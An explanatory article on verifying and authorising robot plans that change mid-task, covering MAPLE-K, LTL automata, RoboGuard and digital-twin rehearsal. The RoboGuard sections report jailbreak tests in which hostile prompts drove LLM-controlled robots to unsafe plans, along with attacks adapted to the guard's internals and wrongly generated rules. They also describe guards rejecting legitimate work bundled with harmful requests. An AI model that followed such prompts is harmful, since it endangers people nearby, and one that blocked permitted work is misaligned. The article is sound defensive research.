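# Checking and authorising robot plans that change during operation

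## What a plan change is and where it can be checked

A robot's plan is the ordered list of actions, the route or the settings that it is due to follow. Long jobs rarely finish on their original plan, because aisles fill up, batteries run down or sensors fail, and a person or program then has to write a new plan while the robot is working. A plan change is any replacement or edit of the plan after operation has begun, whether made by the robot, another program or a person. Checking the change means testing the new plan against rules, and authorising it means deciding that the party behind it is allowed to order it.

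Plan changes are routine. A default set-up in Nav2, an open-source robot navigation package, recomputes the robot's route once a second, according to the manual's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough*. The planner, the component that proposes the plan, has changed recently. It may be a search algorithm, but *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a general-purpose AI model plans the actions and revises them from feedback. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without training for the tasks, had an average success rate of 22.48% across 42 simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 19.34% for a purpose-trained robot model. A failed task is not necessarily dangerous, but a planner that fails more than three times in four gives good reason to test its plans with a checker, a separate component that accepts or rejects them.

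### A blocked aisle

For example, a warehouse robot might be halfway through carrying a 40 kg crate from a storage rack to a packing station when a fallen pallet blocks its aisle. The planner then proposes a new route through a loading bay where people are working.

Whether the robot should go depends on the executor, the world model and the specification as well as the planner. The executor carries out the plan, sending one action after another to the wheels and the lifting gear. The world model is the robot's stored picture of its surroundings and of what its own actions do. It might contain a floor map and the information that driving along a given stretch takes the robot from one end to the other. The specification holds the rules that a plan must satisfy, such as "No faster than walking pace within two metres of a person", written so that a machine can test them.

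*Plan your Self-Adaptation!* (Rezende Silva, John and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a plan in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a common notation for planning problems. A problem consists of a set of objects, an initial state *I* and a goal *G*, both lists of facts. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the action can run, and effects, which are the facts it adds to the state or deletes from it. A plan is a finite list of actions (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) that, applied in order from *I*, leads to a state containing every fact in *G*. For example, driving into the loading bay might have the preconditions "robot at junction" and "bay door open", and its effects would be to delete the first of these facts and add "robot in bay". The definition contains no rules about people, so a plan can satisfy it and still send the robot through a crowd unless somebody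 adds safety rules.

PlanSys2, the planning software that Rezende Silva and colleagues extend, converts the plan into a behaviour tree, a branching program that determines which action runs next. The software keeps testing preconditions during execution, and when one fails, as "aisle clear" has just done, it requests a new plan.

### Four kinds of change

The change that looks mildest is a new trajectory, or timed motion, with the same tasks and destination. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) describes a fleet of mobile robots in which a global planner picks routes on a fixed map and a local planner keeps adjusting trajectories around moving obstacles. The German car industry association VDA publishes VDA 5050, a recommended interface for messages between a central fleet control and mobile robots. Under VDA's *Interface for the Communication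 between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a stretch of route can have a corridor within which the robot may leave its set path to avoid an obstacle. VDA (2026) presented version 3.0, released this spring, as the first to take account of the key characteristics of robots that plan their own trajectories.

A swerve inside the corridor and the detour through the loading bay both count as trajectory changes, because the robot still takes the crate to the same packing station in one uninterrupted drive. But only the detour brings a moving 40 kg load among people, so the kind of change is a poor guide to how much checking it needs.

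Reordering a task changes the sequence of steps but keeps the goal. The robot might set the crate down, do another job and return once the aisle is clear. In a VDA 5050 fleet, an order to recharge can interrupt a transport order. Some rules govern only sequence, such as a rule that the robot must scan a load before entering a cold store. A check of only speeds and distances would pass a plan that breaks such a rule.

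If the planner instead proposes to leave the crate in the loading bay and close the job, it has set a new goal. PDDL defines the goal as part of the problem, so a plan that reaches the new goal is valid under that definition. Whether the new goal is acceptable has to be checked against the original order or decided by a person.

The robot's own settings or software can also change. Rezende Silva and colleagues use the case of an underwater robot that inspects a pipeline. When the water turns murky it switches to a search at lower altitude, and when a thruster fails it reconfigures itself to recover the thruster; neither event touches the task plan. A low battery affects both, because the robot must break off the inspection and recharge, which needs a configuration of its own. Configuration and tasks depend on each other in this way throughout, since the one determines which actions are possible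 and the other which capabilities the robot needs. Suppose the warehouse robot loses its laser scanner and falls back on a camera with a shorter range. Its route stays the same to the centimetre, yet any approval of that route which assumed the scanner has lost its basis. (Whether the law regards such an edit as creating a new machine is a separate matter.)

### The loop behind the change

*Formal Architectural Patterns for Adaptive Robotic Software*, by Baxter, van Acker and colleagues, describes a loop called MAPE-K as the most common pattern for software that adapts to unexpected change. The loop comes from business computing. IBM warned in 2001 that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage, and *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), proposed systems that would manage themselves. In their design, a manager program monitors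 a managed element, such as a printer or a database, analyses the data, plans a response and executes it. All four steps draw on shared knowledge. In the warehouse, monitoring detects that the robot has stopped advancing, analysis traces this to the pallet, planning produces the detour and execution sends it to the wheels. The map is part of the shared knowledge.

The loop relied on being able to undo a bad change, as one of Kephart and Chess's own illustrations shows. An accounting system installs five new software modules, tests run minutes later find faulty output in three of them, and the system goes back to its old version. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) lists the body and its physical contact with the surroundings among the things that set robots apart from such systems. If a robot drops a crate on somebody's foot, restoring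 the old version does not undo the injury. The extended loop MAPLE-K therefore adds a Legitimate step, which accepts or rejects the plan before execution.

### Before, during and after execution

A check before execution can still prevent every harm that it can foresee, because nothing has moved. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes such a check for robots controlled by a language model. The checker steps through the plan symbolically and, after each action, records where the robot is, what it holds, which objects are hot or sharp, and how far away the known people are. Some rules are invariants, which must hold in every state, and others are guards, which must hold just before a particular action. When a rule fails, the checker identifies the step, the action and the condition, and the system tries to repair the plan. It rejects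 the plan after a fixed number of failed repairs. For the loading bay, a minimum distance to people would be an obvious invariant, but it would protect only the people known at the time of the check, not somebody who walks in from the yard a minute later.

During execution, a monitor can compare events with the specification as they happen. Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Predictive Varanus* that such a monitor usually detects a violation only after the bad event. If the robot enters the bay too fast, the rule is already broken when the alert comes. A prompt stop can still keep the robot from reaching anyone, provided the monitor can trigger a fallback (a behaviour verified beforehand, such as a controlled halt).

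Ferrando and colleagues try to reach a verdict sooner by adding a model of what the robot can do next. Their monitor returns "true" if every future that the model allows would satisfy the rule, "false" if none would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In their case study, a rover inspects a simulated nuclear waste store and must turn back when radiation reads orange or red. After such a reading, the monitor reports that the rover can no longer complete its mission, before the rover aborts it. The verdict is only as reliable as the model, and Ferrando and colleagues state that the monitor does not anticipate physical or sensing failures that the model leaves out.

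A check after the robot acts cannot undo harm, but it can catch a crate at the wrong station or a shifted load before the next plan builds on a false report of success. *D-World* (2026) describes a system with a robot gripper that checks before, during and after execution. It first simulates each stretch of motion in a digital twin, a simulation of the particular robot and its setting that is updated with new data. While the robot moves, a monitor compares measured positions with predicted ones and stops the motion when the difference reaches a threshold. When the planner proposes that the task is complete, the system takes a fresh observation and returns any objection to the planner. The later checks add information because they use measurements taken after the simulation ran.

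### Meeting the rules and having permission

Suppose a robot's detour crosses an empty loading bay and keeps to every rule on speed and clearance. The plan passes verification, which checks whether a plan meets the specification. It may well fail authorisation, which checks whether the party ordering the plan is allowed to do so, because nobody in charge of the bay has opened it to robots. Under VDA 5050, the fleet control handles this sort of permission. It holds the full route map and sends each robot only the stretches that it may use. A robot that loses its connection carries out its order as far as the last released point. The robot never receives the restrictions themselves, so it cannot tell from its order alone whether the bay is forbidden or was simply not needed.

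By ten the next morning the bay is busy, and the shift supervisor, who has the authority to do so, releases the route. But the robot's speed setting dates from runs with an empty tray, and with 40 kg on board it cannot stop within the distance its sensors cover. The plan is authorised but unsafe. The VDA recommendation also separates authorisation from safety. It defines no safety requirements and rules out its use as a safety standard, so releasing a stretch of route only gives the robot permission to drive it.

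*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), which deals with software agents, not robots, treats verifying the whole plan and authorising each change as complementary. In one of its examples, an agent given a debugging task may read the code, edit a test and run it in isolation, but may not access credentials or live traffic. The agent may devise a new way to repair the fault, but this does not give it that access. By the same reasoning, an order to deliver a crate could let a robot choose between two aisles without letting it enter the bay. The paper concedes that rechecking the whole plan after every change is a strong alternative, and perhaps the better one when plans are small.

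A program that checks a plan against its specification can also check whether the plan has permission. For example, a designer could add the rule "enter the bay only with a release from fleet control" to the specification. The program would then check for the release, but could not issue it.

### What a guarantee depends on

When a checker accepts a plan, its verdict is conditional on the information it was given. The verifier in *SafeInferCom* (2026), for example, tests a plan against four inputs: a domain *D*, which records what each action requires and does; a starting state *s*₀; a goal *G*; and a set of safety constraints *S*. It labels the plan unsafe, safe but unable to reach the goal, or valid. Any of these inputs can be wrong even when the verifier works correctly, so the paper's guarantee excludes gaps in the model and failures of perception or physical execution.

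*G* and *S* together form the specification. If nobody wrote a rule about braking under load, the morning detour passes the check. *D* and the map belong to the world model. If the map predates a new ramp in the bay, a plan can pass even though it is valid only for the old layout. *s*₀ is the observed state, which is what the sensors report at the time of the check, and it does not include a worker hidden behind a lorry. A guarantee holds only if the specification, the world model and the observed state are all correct. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, lists similar faults that verification can miss, including stale perception and geometrically impossible movements.

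Some of these conditions can themselves be checked. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that a robot can interpret an instruction correctly and still plan for the wrong place if its picture of the scene is out of date. The system it describes, REALM, therefore stores predicted and observed versions of the world as separate entries in a history. All 98 tests in one of its software suites passed, which is evidence that the records are consistent but little evidence of how often they match the room. Ferrando and colleagues' monitor has a separate verdict for behaviour that falls outside its model, because the predictions are then no longer reliable. If a wheel slips on a wet floor and the robot is not where the model puts it, the earlier approval should lapse. A missing rule is harder to detect, because sensor readings can't show that it was left out.

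### Five views

Engineers can agree on all of this and still disagree about what should justify sending the robot through the bay. One view is that a checker should test every changed plan against formal rules and let through only those that meet them. Some engineers would first run the detour in a digital twin, to expose problems that nobody thought to write a rule about. Others would rely on a guard on the robot's motion, which slows or stops it near people whatever the plan contains. Another view is that a person responsible for the bay should approve each change. Alternatively, people could approve limits on areas, speeds and loads in advance, and leave the robot free to replan within them.

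## Checking each changed plan against formal rules

The strictest of the five views is that no changed plan should run until a separate checker has tested it against explicit rules and accepted it. An explicit rule can be read only one way, so any two programs that apply it to the same plan get the same answer. The checker is separate in that it and whatever wrote the plan take no part in each other's work.

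The best argument for this view is that plans are hard to write but comparatively easy to check. A planner may have to search thousands of routes to find the detour through the loading bay, and nobody can predict what a learned planner will propose. Yet a short program can check whether a plan takes the robot into the bay before the robot has scanned it. Engineers can therefore vouch for the checker even when they cannot vouch for the planner, and they can keep the checker when they replace the planner. The checker also applies the same test to a route that a supervisor edits by hand as to one from a language model.

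### A step between Plan and Execute

MAPLE-K comes from RoboSAPIENS, an EU-funded research project on robots that adapt their own software. Baxter and colleagues, who work on the project, give three reasons for separating the Legitimate step from planning. First, a planner cannot always guarantee safety while it is still building the plan. Second, the analysis and planning steps may use neural networks, which make the robot more adaptable but cannot always ensure that it meets its safety requirements, so they conclude that a neural network cannot do the legitimising. Third, a further adaptation loop may rewrite the planner during operation, but safety requirements would rule out rewriting Legitimate. For example, if the warehouse robot's planner retrains overnight on the previous day's traffic jams, the robot still uses the checker that the engineers tested.

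Not everyone accepts the ban on neural networks. RoboGuard, which guards robots controlled by a language model, uses a second language model to write the rules.

Baxter and colleagues define the loop precisely enough to generate code from it. Each of the five steps is a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them when a signal arrives. A sixth state machine passes on the shared knowledge. Legitimate spends most of its time in the state *WaitForSignal*. When Plan has finished planning the detour, it sends a signal that Legitimate receives as *verifyPlan*. Legitimate then moves to *PerformVerification*, where it can read the proposed plan, the recorded sensor data and the results of the analysis. The checks set a single true-or-false variable, *planLegitimated*. If it is true, Legitimate sends *planAccepted* to Execute, which starts on the detour.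 If it is false, Legitimate sends *planRejected* to Plan, which must produce another plan. Either way, Legitimate then returns to *WaitForSignal*.

In this design Plan has no direct line to Execute, so a plan cannot run without a verdict. A plan cannot be half accepted either. Legitimate can store an account of why a plan passed or failed, and Plan can use it in the next attempt. This matters more than it may seem, because a planner that hears only "no" might submit the same detour again. The demonstration by Baxter and colleagues gets by without stored reasons. In it, a small research robot called a TurtleBot 4 has a partly blocked laser scanner and plans a series of spins to see past the obstruction. If Legitimate rejects the spins, the robot uses a default safe plan. (The tests on the physical robot also exposed sensor problems that the simulation had missed.)

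In the standard version the steps run in parallel, so the robot can analyse a new anomaly while Legitimate is still checking the plan for the last one. Plan may then start again without using the result of that check. But *planAccepted* goes to Execute, not to Plan. For example, Plan might submit the detour and then begin on another route because a lorry has backed into the bay. If Legitimate then accepts the detour, Execute could start following it even though Plan has already dropped it, unless the developer adds a way to withdraw a submitted plan. Baxter and colleagues also offer a sequential version, in which each step triggers the next. It is easier to reason about, and they suggest that it may be enough for simpler systems.

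### What goes into the empty box

The generated code leaves *PerformVerification* for the developer to fill in. The state machine therefore guarantees that a verdict comes before execution, but not that the verdict is reliable. The MAPLE-K loop would still be well formed if the developer's code always returned true.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check a robot's software against formal requirements. An engineer states each requirement by filling in a template in restricted English, and a generator turns it into a formal assertion. One of three established tools then checks the assertion against a model of the software. FDR explores the model's possible behaviours, PRISM computes probabilities, and Isabelle is a theorem prover. The results go into an assurance case, which is a structured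 argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe. One case study is an unscrewing robot that changes its behaviour during operation when it finds a new type of screw.

Yan and colleagues suggest that the legitimisation component could update the assurance case whenever the robot is about to adapt, and block any adaptation that would undermine it. The update can be automatic as long as the requirements stay the same, but if they change, a person has to restate them in the restricted English. That seems sensible for a warehouse, where routes change by the minute but the rule about scanning the bay might last for years.

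Two other RoboSAPIENS studies examine how well the checking works. According to *UAMTERS* (2026), Legitimate needs test suites that can determine whether a planned action is safe, but existing research mostly generates tests without evaluating their quality. The paper proposes mutation analysis, in which engineers deliberately add faults to the system and measure how well the tests detect them. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) alters the points on a ship's route so that the ship should adapt, to test whether Plan selects a suitable adaptation and Legitimate verifies it properly.

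### A second check at the robot

Legitimate's verdict, like any checker's, depends on assumptions, such as that the bay door is open and the floor is dry. RoboSAPIENS also adds a trustworthiness checker directly at the robot's controls to keep testing whether the assumptions hold, according to the project's official progress report, *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, in the EU research database CORDIS. In the design by Baxter and colleagues, this checker can sit in a layer between the loop and the robot, where it uses data from the shared knowledge to validate what the loop sends.

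The designers wanted both checks because each catches problems that the other would miss or find too late. If Legitimate accepts the detour at 10:00 and a leaking pallet wets the floor at 10:01, the verdict was correct but no longer applies, and Legitimate will not check again until Plan submits something new. The trustworthiness checker can detect the wet floor and hold back the next command. On its own, however, it would find some problems too late. A robot with too little charge to cross the bay and return can obey every command correctly until it stops in the middle, whereas a check of the whole plan would have caught the problem at the start. The trustworthiness checker can also vet movements that the loop orders outside any accepted plan, such as a short test drive to find out why a wheel is dragging.

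The two safeguards are not fully independent if both rely on the same shared knowledge of the bay, because a worker missed by a camera could then be missing from both checks. For real redundancy, a developer would have to give the trustworthiness checker some sensor readings of its own.

The project is also still building this part. Under NTNU's work plan, *Methods to produce MAPE-K trustworthiness checkers ensuring safe self-adaptation (Fraunhofer lead)*, the partners generate formally verified checkers from LTL specifications in months 12 to 27 and connect them to the loop in months 25 to 36. The project began in January 2024, so the connecting work falls in 2026. RoboSAPIENS aims for technology readiness level 4, which means validation in a laboratory. So far there is good evidence that engineers can build the architecture, but not yet much evidence that it makes a working warehouse safer.

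### One rule on the loading bay

Take the rule "do not enter the bay until the robot has scanned it". In linear temporal logic (LTL), the common formal language for rules about order, it reads

¬*enter* W *scan*

The sign ¬ means "not", and W is the operator "weak until". The part on the left must stay true until the part on the right happens. If the part on the right never happens, the part on the left must stay true for good. LTL also has a strong until, written U, which additionally demands that the part on the right does happen at some point. The two are related by

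*p* W *q* = (*p* U *q*) or G *p*

where G means "always". The difference matters in practice. With U, a robot that carries its crate down a different aisle would break the rule by failing to scan a bay that it never visits.

To apply the rule, a checker turns it into an automaton, a small machine that reads the plan one action at a time. This one has three states and starts in *Unscanned*. From there, "scan bay" leads to *Scanned*, "enter bay" leads to *Violated*, and any other action changes nothing. Once the automaton reaches *Scanned* or *Violated*, it stays there. The checker rejects the plan if the automaton finishes in *Violated* and accepts it otherwise.

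| Step | Plan A | State afterwards | Plan B | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drive to junction | Unscanned | drive to junction | Unscanned |
| 2 | enter bay | Violated | scan bay from doorway | Scanned |
| 3 | scan bay | Violated | enter bay | Scanned |
| 4 | drive to packing station | Violated | drive to packing station | Scanned |
| Verdict | | rejected | | accepted |

Both plans drive to the same places and include a scan, so a check for missing actions alone would pass both. The automaton rejects Plan A because its steps are in the wrong order, and it can identify step 2 as the error, which is information the planner needs for its next attempt. A plan that uses another aisle finishes in *Unscanned* and also passes.

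Engineers can use the same automaton to monitor the robot while it drives. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024), which extends a monitoring framework for the Robot Operating System, describes monitors generated automatically from LTL. On the loading bay, such a monitor has to report "undecided" while it is in *Unscanned*, because the robot may still keep or break the rule. A checker that has the complete plan can always decide whether the plan keeps the rule.

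The rule allows some undesirable plans. Once the automaton is in *Scanned* it stays there, so the robot may scan the bay at nine, leave, and return at noon, when lorries are there, without scanning again. The engineer can prevent this by adding a second rule, G(*leave* → (¬*enter* W *scan*)), which requires a new scan after every exit. A harder problem is that a scan satisfies the rule even if it finds four people in the bay. The engineer could redefine *scan* as "scan completed and nobody found", but nobody knows the result before the robot scans. The checker then has to assume that the bay is empty, and that assumption has to be tested at the doorway.

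When a plan changes mid-drive, the checker needs the history of what the robot has already done as well as the new plan, because that history determines the state in which the automaton should start. Suppose the robot has scanned the bay and is about to enter when it receives a new plan whose first action is "enter bay". A checker that restarts the automaton in *Unscanned* will reject this plan, even though the scan has been done. The only harm here is a needless second scan, but restarting would be dangerous under a rule such as "after carrying chemicals, do not touch food crates until the gripper is clean". When the robot has carried chemicals under the old plan, the new plan doesn't include that step, so a checker without the history would let a dirty gripper touch the food.

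### Rules written for the scene at hand

A person can write the bay rule by hand because the bay has a name and a known purpose. Writing rules is harder when the robot enters places nobody has described beforehand. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025; accepted for publication in February 2026) presents RoboGuard, a system for such places. A language model writes the rules for the current scene, and an automaton checks the plan against them.

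Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard a list of the robot's possible actions and some general rules in plain English. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. During operation, the robot supplies its world model, a graph of the places and objects it has found and the paths between them. The language model reasons step by step through each general rule and writes LTL constraints that fit this graph. If the graph contains a construction area, "avoid hazardous areas" might become G ¬*goto*(*construction area*), which means "never go to the construction area". RoboGuard joins all the constraints into one formula, φ_safe, turns it into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through the automaton, much as in the table above.

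The model that writes the rules never receives the user's instructions, so a hostile user may be able to make the planner produce almost any plan but has no direct way to influence the rules. I think this is the best idea in the design. It also helps when nobody is attacking the robot, because a confused instruction cannot change the rules either.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, each worded ten ways, in three types of simulated surroundings, for a total of 210 trials per method of attack. Both the planner and the rule writer used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The most effective hostile prompts led to unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and in 2.3%, or about five trials, with it. The latter figure rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see the guard's internal state and adjust the prompts to it. The planner completed all the safe tasks with and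 without the guard. In a further test, the designers swapped in rules for disaster response, and unsafe execution fell from 97.5% to 2.5%.

The researchers then removed parts of RoboGuard to see what they contributed, testing only in the office-building scenes, where the complete system let through 4.3%. The figure rose to 12.8% when the language model wrote its rules without reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random. Adding randomness alone did not change the figure. The automaton worked the same way in every version, so the whole rise from 4.3% to 25.7% came from worse rules.

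Ravichandran and colleagues also tested the guard on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot that built its map as it drove. Under hostile prompting, the robot complied with all 35 harmful requests without the guard and none with it, and it still completed ten safe tasks with the guard on. They say the guard did better than in simulation because the simulated scenes were harder. Chance may also have contributed, since at the simulated failure rate of 2.3%, there is a more than 40% probability of seeing no failures in 35 trials.

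In one of these trials, the robot's map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard generated no rule about them and let the robot explore. When the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a rule and blocked a plan that would have ended in a collision. Because the rules can change with the map, a plan that passed an earlier check may need another one even if the plan itself hasn't changed.

### What RoboGuard's theorem covers

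According to RoboGuard's theorem, its checking module always provides a safe plan, whatever the planner proposes. "Safe" here means that the plan satisfies φ_safe, the rules that the language model has just written. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge this and trace their failures to missing or unsuitable rules. In some scenes, for instance, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The 2.3% therefore does not contradict the theorem, because the automaton still enforced its rules in those trials, even though they were the wrong ones.

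Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same diagnosis in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, where they compared RoboGuard with their own method, RuleGraph. They used the original 70 harmful requests and a new set of 97 longer instructions, most of which mix legitimate jobs with a harmful one.

| Test of RoboGuard | Rule writer | Harmful plans let through |
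|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, simulation | GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| The same, attacker sees the guard's internals | GPT-4o | 5.2% |
| Taheri and colleagues, original requests | GPT-4o | 5.71% |
| The same, attacker sees the guard's internals | GPT-4o | 10.00% |
| The same requests, different model | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10.00% |
| Longer, mostly mixed instructions | GPT-4o | 9.28% |

Taheri and colleagues report that every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard did so because of a wrongly generated rule. In one example, the instruction combined a harmless errand with leaving an oven on and its door open. The language model should have written a rule to prevent this fire hazard, but it wrote G ¬*switchoff*(*oven*), "never switch the oven off", and the automaton accepted the plan. Taheri and colleagues have a rival method to promote, and they designed the longer instructions to expose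 this sort of weakness, so their percentages deserve some caution. But their explanation of the failures matches that of RoboGuard's own designers. The result with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shows that a newer model does not automatically write better rules, although it is a small model and the strongest ones might do better.

The theorem also provides less than it seems to. Ravichandran and colleagues write that RoboGuard follows the proposed plan as far as the safety rules allow, but their printed algorithm does less. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the algorithm returns the whole plan. Otherwise it returns φ_safe, which is a set of rules rather than a list of actions. It does not delete the offending step or look for the nearest safe plan. Given Plan A for the loading bay, it would return "do not enter until the robot has scanned", not Plan B. Some other component has to turn the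 rule back into actions. The working software may do more than the printed steps, since the proof refers to an earlier method for planning under conflicting rules.

A robot that stands still obeys every "never" rule, so in the worst case the safe plan is to halt. Halting is often acceptable, but less so if the robot stops in front of a fire exit with a 40 kg crate.

The theorem's proof also assumes that the rules are "co-safe", meaning that a finite stretch of behaviour can show that the robot has kept them. "Never go to the construction area" is not normally co-safe, because however long the robot has stayed out, it could still go in next. The proof works if "never" means "at no point in this plan", which is how the algorithm uses it. The guarantee then covers only that plan, and the next plan needs its own check. Because every check starts in the automaton's initial state, the next check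 would not account for the chemicals already on the gripper unless the language model found them in the world model and wrote a rule about them.

Accepting or rejecting a plan as a whole can also block useful work. RoboGuard's perfect record on safe tasks comes from simple requests, such as finding somewhere to sit or counting chairs. On the longer instructions of Taheri and colleagues, it produced the right outcome in only 16.49% of cases, because it must either let the harmful part through or reject the legitimate part too. RuleGraph splits the instruction up, drops the harmful parts and plans for the rest. It let no harmful plan through on either set and handled 83.51% of the longer instructions correctly. However, RuleGraph uses a language model to judge whether each plan keeps the rules, so it is supported by good test results rather than a theorem like RoboGuard's. Whether a learned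 model should make such judgements is disputed.

### Older and newer ways to apply the rules

Automated plan checking was in use long before language models wrote plans. VAL, a validator for plans in PDDL, dates from the planning competitions of the early 2000s. It checks whether a plan meets PDDL's definition of a valid plan, which by itself contains no safety rules. In 2006 PDDL gained constraints on order, including "sometime-before", which could express the bay rule. VAL's result is final in a competition, where the problem description is complete, but it cannot be final in a warehouse, where the description may omit something relevant.

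SELP, a planner that Wu, Xiong and colleagues published in 2025, applies the rules while it generates the plan. As Taheri and colleagues describe it, SELP has a language model translate the user's command into LTL several times and keeps the formula on which most of the translations agree. It then builds the automaton for that formula and blocks any next action that would make the formula impossible to satisfy. If the formula contained the bay rule, SELP would block "enter bay" as long as the automaton was in *Unscanned*. It could therefore never generate Plan A, so there would be no need to reject that plan and wait for another.

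SELP takes its formula from the user's command, so its vote among translations guards against a mistranslation but not against a dangerous command. Rules inside a planner also protect only the plans that the planner writes. The supervisor's hand-edited route never goes through SELP, and neither does an old plan that the robot resumes after somebody has rearranged the bay. A separate checker covers both cases. An engineer can use the two together, with rules in the planner to reduce the number of rejected plans and a separate checker to catch what those rules miss.

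All these methods treat actions as certain, so that after "enter bay" the robot is in the bay. Real wheels slip. Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, check plans for a world in which actions can go wrong. In their running example, a robot on a grid must visit three goals in order. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and slips to either side with probability 0.15. As they point out, simply running a plan verifies it when every action has a certain outcome, but a single run proves little on this grid. The bay rule's counterpart therefore includes a probability:

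P≥0.8 [¬*at*₂ U *at*₁]

The robot must have a probability of at least 0.8 of avoiding the second goal until it has reached the first. The formula uses the strong until operator, which requires the robot to eventually reach the first goal, because visiting that goal is part of the job.

A language model writes the plan as an ordered list of rules, each stating which moves the robot may make under a certain condition. The same list can be used on many maps. Before every run, PRISM calculates the worst-case probability for each requirement on the current map, and the system uses the list only if it meets every requirement. Otherwise, the system tries the other lists in its library and then requests a new one from the language model. If that also fails, it postpones the run by default. In one example, the current list reaches 0.793, below the required 0.8, so the system rejects it and obtains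 a new one that reaches 0.822. On grid maps not used to write the lists, PRISM verified the lists in about 90% of cases, compared with at most 77% for Arya and colleagues' baseline methods.

This comes close to what Baxter and colleagues had in mind for Legitimate. A conventional program decides whether to accept what the learned model proposes, and the requirements are fixed beforehand, so the language model cannot write a rule that protects the oven. However, somebody has to supply the probabilities. The figure of 0.793 is only 0.007 from the threshold, and an engineer estimating how often wheels slip on a warehouse floor is unlikely to be that accurate. A threshold of 0.8 also allows the robot to miss the requirement in one run out of five, which is fine for a benchmark, but a bay with people in it would need a far stricter threshold.

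Some dangers are hard to express as rules about actions. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that LTL may be unsuitable where the robot's dynamics are critical to safety. The automaton for the loading bay treats "enter bay" as the same action whether the robot's tray is empty or holds 40 kg. Whether the crate tips over on the turn by the door depends on its centre of gravity, the tyres and the slope of the floor, none of which appear in the list of actions that the checker reads.

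## Rehearsing the changed plan in simulation

A simulation can show whether the crate will tip on the turn by the door because it calculates the forces on the crate instead of treating "enter bay" as a single step. Engineers who prefer this kind of check also object more broadly that formal rules can rarely give a truthful yes or no in an open environment. When the robot turns into the bay, there may be two people in it or five, the floor may be damp, and the crate may have slid to one side of the tray. Almost any useful plan fails under some combination of these conditions, so a checker that required proof for every combination would reject nearly every plan. If it assumed the difficult combinations never occurred, its proof would apply only to a simpler bay than the real one. These engineers would rather run the changed plan many times in a model, estimate how often it fails, and accept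 it if the risk is low enough.

Rehearsal also means that people checking a plan don't have to predict how it will fail. They need to define failure, such as "crate on the floor", but they don't need to list its causes, because the simulated physics can produce causes that nobody thought of. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots and other machines, describes a system that loads generated code for industrial robots into the manufacturer's simulator. The simulator exposed faults that checks of the code itself had missed, including a suction gripper that let go at the wrong height and targets that the arm could not reach.

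The two approaches can share a checker. RoboSAPIENS intends its Legitimate step to use both model checking and experiments in a digital twin. (NASA's engineers also rehearse Mars rover drives in simulation, although people give the final approval.)

### From live data to a verdict

The rehearsal starts by loading the current state into the twin. For the detour, this includes the robot's position, speed and battery charge, the load on its tray, the latest map and the people its sensors can detect. Like the automaton for the bay rule, the twin also needs a record of what the robot has already done.

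Next, the program varies whatever the sensors can't measure exactly. The crate may weigh 40 kg on the scales, give or take 1 kg, and its centre of gravity could be anywhere within 10 cm of the middle. Nobody knows exactly how well the tyres grip the floor or where people will walk. An engineer gives each of these quantities a probability distribution, preferably based on measurements, and the program draws new values for every run, because otherwise the runs might all be identical.

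The simulated robot then carries out the whole plan. It should use the same control software as the real one, including the fallbacks, because an emergency stop on a damp floor could itself throw the crate off.

Afterwards a program scores each run. The automaton for the bay rule can do part of the scoring, since it can check a simulated robot's actions as easily as a written plan. Other scores come from the physics, such as the smallest distance to a person or the largest tilt of the crate. Safety should be scored separately from success. Li and colleagues cite a test in which some learned robot controllers completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but behaved unsafely in 18–28% of episodes. The scoring code can also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite an audit of seven simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs. In one case, the code counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in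 a bin.

Finally, the checker compares the share of failed runs with a limit that people have set in advance. Each kind of failure needs its own limit, because one collision in fifty runs is not tolerable even if one late delivery in fifty may be. If the plan exceeds a limit, the checker can return the failed runs to the planner. For example, if the crate fell only when it sat off-centre and the robot took the turn at full speed, the planner could keep the route and slow the robot at the door.

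### How many runs are enough

Three failures in 1,000 runs might reflect a real risk of 3 in 1,000, or of 1 in 1,000 and some bad luck. Statistical model checking is a method for deciding how far to trust such a count. It takes a model *M* of the robot and its surroundings and a rule φ, usually in temporal logic, and tests whether

P_M(φ) ≥ *p*

which means that a random run of the model keeps the rule with a probability of at least *p*. Traditional model checking explores every state that the model can reach. The statistical version simulates runs until it has enough evidence, and it can estimate the probability as well as test it against *p*.

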